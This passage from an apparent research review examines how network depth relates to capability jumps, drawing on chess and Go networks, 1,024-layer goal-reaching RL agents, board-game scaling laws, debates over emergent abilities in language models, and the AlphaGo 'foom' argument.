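Other designs get more from a similar number of layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a recent Leela network with 15 layers and a width of 1,024. BT4 treats each of the 64 squares as a token and plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's transformers outperform their own models of similar size with less computation, thanks to adaptations for chess.

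### Looking ahead within the layers

A network that plays well without search might recognize familiar patterns, or its layers might carry out a short search of their own. Ruoss and colleagues tested networks of different depths partly because each layer could take the calculation a step further.

Erik Jenner and colleagues found direct evidence of this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied an older Leela transformer, as the Leela team notes in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). On selected puzzles, they altered the network's internal state at one square at a time. Altering the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually strong effect. A simple probe could predict that later move with 92% accuracy. The alterations show that the network was using information about future moves. However, the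 puzzles had a clear best line, and looking two turns ahead is far less than a tree search does.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines a network whose playing strength a user can set without changing its weights. The researchers switched off attention heads to find which layers a move depended on. As they raised the setting from 700 to 2,500 Elo, moves such as forks, which attack two pieces at once, came to depend on later layers.

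Greater confidence in those moves doesn't explain the shift, because the researchers found that alternative moves that became less likely as the setting rose also shifted later, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. Blunders shifted even further. A higher setting seems to move the processing of both good and bad moves into later layers, so the shift isn't evidence that later layers hold better ideas.

### What AlphaZero's network learned

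McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a network that had never seen a human game. They trained linear probes on the output of each of its 20 blocks, at many points during the network's training. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to harder ones, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). As a control, they trained the same probes directly on the board position.

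Many concepts were easier to read from the network's internal state than from the board. The layers can't add information about the position, since everything is already on the board, but they can put it in a form that later layers can use with a simple weighted sum. This is the kind of gradual construction Bengio hoped for. But McGrath and colleagues point out that probes show only correlation.

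Many of the concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first its estimate of who was winning depended mostly on material, meaning the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only much later. Since the network's depth was constant, this shows that a network can keep acquiring subtler concepts without new layers. The order is one of training time, so it doesn't show that material belongs to early layers and king safety to late ones.

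Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have. They compared its preferred line of play with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction in a layer's activity that separated the two. If the preferred line scores higher along that direction at every step, the direction may represent the reason for the plan.

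The researchers kept one of these directions only if examples of it taught an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to find the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

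The difference between AlphaZero's games and human games became visible only after the network's layers had processed the positions. For equal numbers of positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own, the network's input varied in about as many independent ways (730 and 728). By the last block, the network's representations of AlphaZero's positions varied in more independent ways than those of the human positions (8,269 against 7,857).

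Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new puzzles afterward. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board, while AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side. This was only a before-and-after test on four people, but it suggests that people can learn some of what the network had learned. The new concepts mostly combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual human principles, so they extend human chess knowledge but are not at a higher level of abstraction.

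### Simple rules that strong programs miss

AlphaGo Zero learned the elements of Go in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group, sometimes across the whole board. Beginners learn it in their first lessons, because each step repeats the last. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later than other ideas. In theory, a long chain of simple steps should be hard for a network with a fixed number of layers. Cazenave's networks avoid this problem because their input already marks which stones are caught in a ladder.

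A more serious gap concerns capture itself. A player captures a group of connected stones, whatever its shape, by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly. It mainly won by letting KataGo build a ring-shaped group and then gradually surrounding it. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. The same method worked against other leading programs, and a strong amateur learned to win with it without a computer's help.

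KataGo had played millions of games and judged ordinary groups better than any person. Its failure on rings suggests that it had learned how groups in its training games usually fare rather than a general rule for whether a group can survive. Marcus made the same complaint about the Breakout program and its walls. KataGo also used tree search, but a search that relies on the network to judge positions tends to inherit the network's mistakes. Separate work from 2022, mentioned by Schut and colleagues, found AlphaZero vulnerable to small changes in a position.

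Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on positions built to show the weakness, trained it against new attackers over repeated rounds, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring. Since the transformer failed too, the weakness doesn't come only from the way convolutions pass information between neighbouring points. None of the tests varied depth alone, so they don't show whether more layers would help.

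## How a plateau can coexist with a jump in capability

Results from simulated robots are harder to reconcile with a depth plateau than results from Go programs. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 4 to 1,024 layers to reach goals, and performance often jumped at a particular depth. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by acting and seeing what happens.

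### Agents with up to 1,024 layers

The agents control a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid body, and in several tasks the ant or humanoid must get through a maze. Each agent receives its current state and a goal, but no demonstrations. Its score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spends near the goal.

Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how well an action serves a goal. The critic contains two encoders. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other turns a goal into a list of the same length. The closer the two lists are, the more promising the action is.

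To train the critic, the researchers take a state and an action from a recorded attempt, along with a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. They mix this later state with states from other attempts, and the critic has to pick it out. If the right state is at a distance of 1 and two wrong ones are at 2 and 4, the critic gives the right one a probability of

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.71

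Training raises this probability by moving matching lists closer together and the others further apart. Even a failed attempt is useful, because the place where the agent ended up can serve as a goal.

Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues used blocks of four layers with residual connections, and deepened the actor and both encoders together. These are the scores for seven of their ten tasks:

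| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

The gains reported in the paper's abstract range from 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios come from tasks in which the shallow agent almost never reached the goal, so they exaggerate how well the deep agent did. In the Humanoid Big Maze, the 64-layer agent spent only 6% of its time near the goal. But the score of 649 in the open Humanoid task is a large improvement even in absolute terms.

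In many tasks, most of the improvement came at one critical depth (8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze). These figures are rough because each depth tested was double the previous one. A critical depth of 64 means that performance rose a lot somewhere between 32 and 64 layers, but the results can't show whether that rise was sudden or gradual.

Adding layers also changed how the agents behaved. With 4 layers, the humanoid falls over or throws itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walks there upright. In the U-Maze, a humanoid with 64 layers struggles at the wall and collapses, while one with 256 layers folds forward and vaults over it, or sits on top and wriggles across. Scores in this maze were still rising when the critic had 1,024 layers. The researchers kept the actor at 512 layers because its loss exploded at 1,024. Training this configuration took 134 hours, compared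 with 3.2 hours for the 4-layer agent.

Extra parameters don't explain the gains. In the three tasks where the researchers compared depth with width, a network with 8 layers and a width of 256 beat one with 4 layers and a width of 2,048. The number of parameters grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width, though Wang and colleagues write the reverse. Excluding the first and last layers, the 8-layer network has about 0.5 million weights and the wide one about 16.8 million (depth times the square of width). The paper also reports 35 million parameters for a 4-layer network of width 2,048 and only 2 million for a 32-layer network of width 256, which contradicts its stated rule. Correcting the slip strengthens the case for depth, because the deeper network won with far fewer parameters.

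### Why the agents improved, and where depth failed

A better agent visits more of the maze, which gives it better data to learn from. To separate this effect from the deeper network's greater ability to learn, the researchers had one "collector" agent gather all the data, then trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improved both the data and the network's ability to learn from it, and each improvement reinforced the other. This feedback loop can turn a modest improvement in learning into a large difference in the final score.

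The deeper critics also represented the maze differently. A 4-layer critic judged positions by their straight-line distance from the goal, even with a wall in the way, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the route around the wall. In another experiment, the researchers trained an ant only on goals within 3 units of its starting point, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. With 4 layers it reached only the nearest new goals, 4 units away, while with 64 layers it sometimes reached the farthest. Joining short familiar routes into a longer one is a form of compositional generalization, though the ant did it in a maze with the training layout.

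Depth didn't help every method. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, two standard algorithms that learn partly from their own later predictions of reward, gained nothing beyond 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Extra depth also didn't help QRL or behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions. When agents using the contrastive method learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring, going from 4 layers to 64 drastically lowered performance in two of three tasks and slightly improved it in the third.

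In both humanoid mazes, the 64-layer agent did no better than SAC with a standard-size network. In the U-Maze, SAC needed about 3 hours of training and the 64-layer agent needed 47. The U-Maze therefore seems to require 64 layers only if the agent learns by the contrastive method. The critical depth depends on both the task and the training method, so it doesn't measure how much abstraction the maze requires.

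### Smooth progress in board games

The results are different for board games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from one layer with a single unit to eight layers with 1,024 units each.

For each amount of training computation, Jones took the highest rating that any model reached. On every board, the resulting curve starts flat at random play, climbs by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, and flattens again at perfect play. Where the curve climbs, a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Jones had wondered whether ratings would spike, as if a model had discovered a key insight, but he found no spikes. He acknowledged that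 this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Both flat stretches could mislead an observer. The curve flattens at the top because no one can improve on perfect play. The flat stretch at the bottom lasts only until there is enough computation to beat random play. That amount rises fourfold each time the board grows by one row and column, so it is 4⁶, or 4,096, times greater on the 9 × 9 board than on the 3 × 3. A researcher who stopped just before performance began to rise on the large board would see only a plateau at random play.

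Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found equally smooth curves for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. They write the expected score of program i against program j as

E = 1 / (1 + (Nⱼ/Nᵢ)^0.88)

where N is the number of parameters. A program with twice as many parameters as its opponent should score about 65%. In both games, the curves stayed smooth until the programs approached perfect play.

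These results don't rule out a critical depth. Neumann and Gros varied the width of their networks but kept the number of layers fixed. Jones varied depth, width and training time together and kept the best result, which can hide abrupt changes in performance caused by any one of them. The curves for the individual training runs behind his smooth curve were S-shaped.

Smooth growth also has exceptions. Neumann and Gros (2024) report in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that in Checkers and the West African game Oware, ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell. Players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same positions. The larger Oware networks judged these common endings better but the openings worse. This hurt their play, because openings decide many games, while search can work out a nearly empty board without much help. A ceiling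 in the game did not cause the drop, since Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

Part of the contrast with the maze agents comes from how researchers measure performance. Elo can distinguish two very weak players because they also play each other, but the maze score is close to zero both for a humanoid that falls at the first step and for one that almost gets past the wall.

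### How a shrinking gain becomes a sudden success

A task with many steps can turn smooth progress into a jump. Suppose an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, and each doubling of its layers halves its chance of error at any one step. These numbers are invented:

| Layers | Accuracy per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 0.02% | 4 |
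| 8 | 92% | 1.5% | 8 |
| 16 | 96% | 13% | 17 |
| 32 | 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 64 | 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 128 | 99.5% | 78% | 138 |

Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers raises the accuracy per step by eight percentage points, but doubling it from 32 to 64 raises it by only one. This looks like a depth plateau on a test of single steps, even though the 4-layer agent almost never completes the whole task and the 64-layer agent usually does.

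Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of the table sets s to 0.5. As p gets close to 1, H rises very steeply, so tests of short tasks can make progress seem slower than it is on long ones.

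The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

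Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. Wrong answers in the record of earlier turns were another cause. When the researchers planted some there, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models completed more turns, but they differed in width and training as well as depth. The experiment supports the idea that small differences in reliability matter a lot over a long task, but it doesn't confirm the exact curve in the table.

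### When the measure creates the jump

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small language models seem to lack it completely and larger ones have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the models' answers.

If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores about p⁵. Raising p from 50% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5. Exact-match scoring therefore makes the small models look unable to add, although they get half the digits right.

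Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, the jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance when only fully correct answers counted. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One is exact match, and the other is whether the model gave the correct option in a multiple-choice question the highest probability.

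This is a strong argument against reading every jump as a sudden change inside the network. A finer measure helps people anticipate the jump, but the threshold still matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a humanoid that almost clears the wall has still failed to get over it.

The argument also doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the MMLU exam and on school mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. On MMLU, the same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer, which can change smoothly. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold, though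 Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. Extra layers could therefore lower the loss a little at a time and still take a model across such a threshold.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out a weakness in one of the statistics behind the BIG-Bench result. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call the last step a jump, but the statistic is only 8.5, too low to count as one. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which performance remains discontinuous under other measures. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

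The experiment most relevant to depth is in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size, they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did the longer sums well and one that did them badly. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss instead of scoring whether each answer was exactly right.

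As networks got bigger, the share in the successful group mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seed. But one-layer networks failed at every width tested, although they were perfect on sums of the trained lengths. When the researchers varied depth at a fixed width, successful networks first appeared at three layers. The critical depth in this task therefore depended partly on a limit to what very shallow networks could learn and partly on the random seed.

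### The argument over AlphaGo

AlphaGo's rise set off a broader argument about whether AI improves smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier debated "foom", an extremely fast rise in AI capability, with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted it would happen.

When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0, Yudkowsky wrote that computer Go had moved at least a decade ahead of its trend. He took this as proof that new algorithms can produce sudden gains, even without AI systems that improve themselves. Go mattered to him because people play it largely by intuition. He reasoned that if a fairly simple neural network could acquire that intuition, human intelligence might depend on simpler principles than many people thought.

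AlphaGo Zero strengthened Yudkowsky's case the following year. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he recalls that Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized components from many companies, and had doubted that architecture, a system's basic design, mattered as much. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries and had a simpler design than its predecessors, yet it beat them. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player. Yudkowsky admits that Go is a closed system that lets a program practise against itself, but points out that people had needed centuries to learn to play it well.

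The ablations of AlphaGo Zero support him on architecture, since two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. But Hanson could reasonably reply that DeepMind had borrowed one of the two, the residual connection, from other researchers. Go also allows unlimited practice with exact rules and a clear result, which most work does not. Accumulated knowledge may matter far more where experiments are slow or mistakes have serious consequences. One reader who found Hanson more convincing added that a single program is one data point, and that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be better evidence.

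Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered an economic explanation. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalls it, Go was not a competitive industry, and competitive industries should see smaller jumps. When few people work on a problem, useful improvements can go unexploited for years until a well-funded team collects several at once. If many companies are spending heavily, one of them will probably have found each improvement earlier, so progress will look smoother. The commenter replied that companies might all be pursuing the wrong thing. Even a competitive industry could overlook the most important ingredient if that ingredient has little commercial value until it is nearly complete.

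Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether AlphaGo had beaten the trend, arguing that its performance was not so surprising given its hardware, its data and the effort behind it. A chart of ratings by year does not distinguish a small research project from a large company's programme. If ratings are plotted against computation instead, a sudden rise may be the usual gain from a sudden increase in spending. Brundage's graph of AlphaGo's ratings showed that exponential growth in hardware brought roughly linear gains, or less.

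How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware depends on how quickly playing strength in Go rises with computation, which nobody in the dispute knew. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. In Jones's scaling law for Hex, each tenfold increase in computation adds 500 points, and at that rate DeepMind would have needed about 140 times as much computation as its rivals to get this lead from computation alone. Neumann and Gros found a rate of only about 220 points in Connect Four and Pentago, which would raise the requirement to about 80,000 times. A large company competing with small teams and hobbyists could plausibly have had 140 times as much computation, but at the lower rate, better methods would have to explain most of the jump. Neither rate comes from Go, so hardware could account for nearly all of AlphaGo's lead or very little of it.

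### Which explanation fits which jump

A depth plateau and a jump can occur together for four different reasons, and each predicts something that researchers can check:

| Reason for the jump | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Developers add a second ingredient, such as search | Removing it undoes the jump while the layers stay the same |
| Developers remove an obstacle to training | Extra layers help with the new method and not with the old one |
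| A smooth gain crosses a threshold | A finer measure improves steadily before the jump |
| Resources rise suddenly | The jump shrinks when plotted against computation instead of time |

The evidence for a second ingredient is strongest for the Go programs. AlphaGo Zero lost 2,130 Elo points without its search, although its network was unchanged. But earlier Go programs had also used search, so search alone can't have caused the jump of 2015. The combination of search with deep networks was new. Residual connections probably removed an obstacle as well, although DeepMind's test changed both the connections and the network's depth at once.

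The jump in the goal-reaching agents' performance is consistent with the removal of an obstacle. Extra layers helped with the contrastive method but not with SAC or TD3. Removing layer normalization made the deep agents much worse, and replacing the smoother Swish function with ReLU reduced the gains from depth. The familiar limit of about four layers was therefore a plateau under particular training methods, much like the one that residual connections removed in image networks. The gains may look more abrupt than they are because the score counts only time spent within a set distance of the goal. Recording how far each agent gets through the maze, over many random seeds and at depths between 32 and 64, would show how much of the jump is real.

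In language models, a smooth gain crossing a threshold explains many of the jumps in arithmetic and multiple-choice tests. It only partly explains the addition experiment, because one-layer networks failed however wide they were. Reasoning models differ because they also write out intermediate steps. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four additions in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, did more than 100.

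A sudden rise in resources is the hardest explanation to confirm. It probably contributed to AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs, but how much it contributed depends on how quickly ratings rise with computation in Go. Measuring its contribution would require training Go programs of one design with widely different amounts of computation, as Jones did for Hex, and then comparing AlphaGo's computation with that of the earlier programs.
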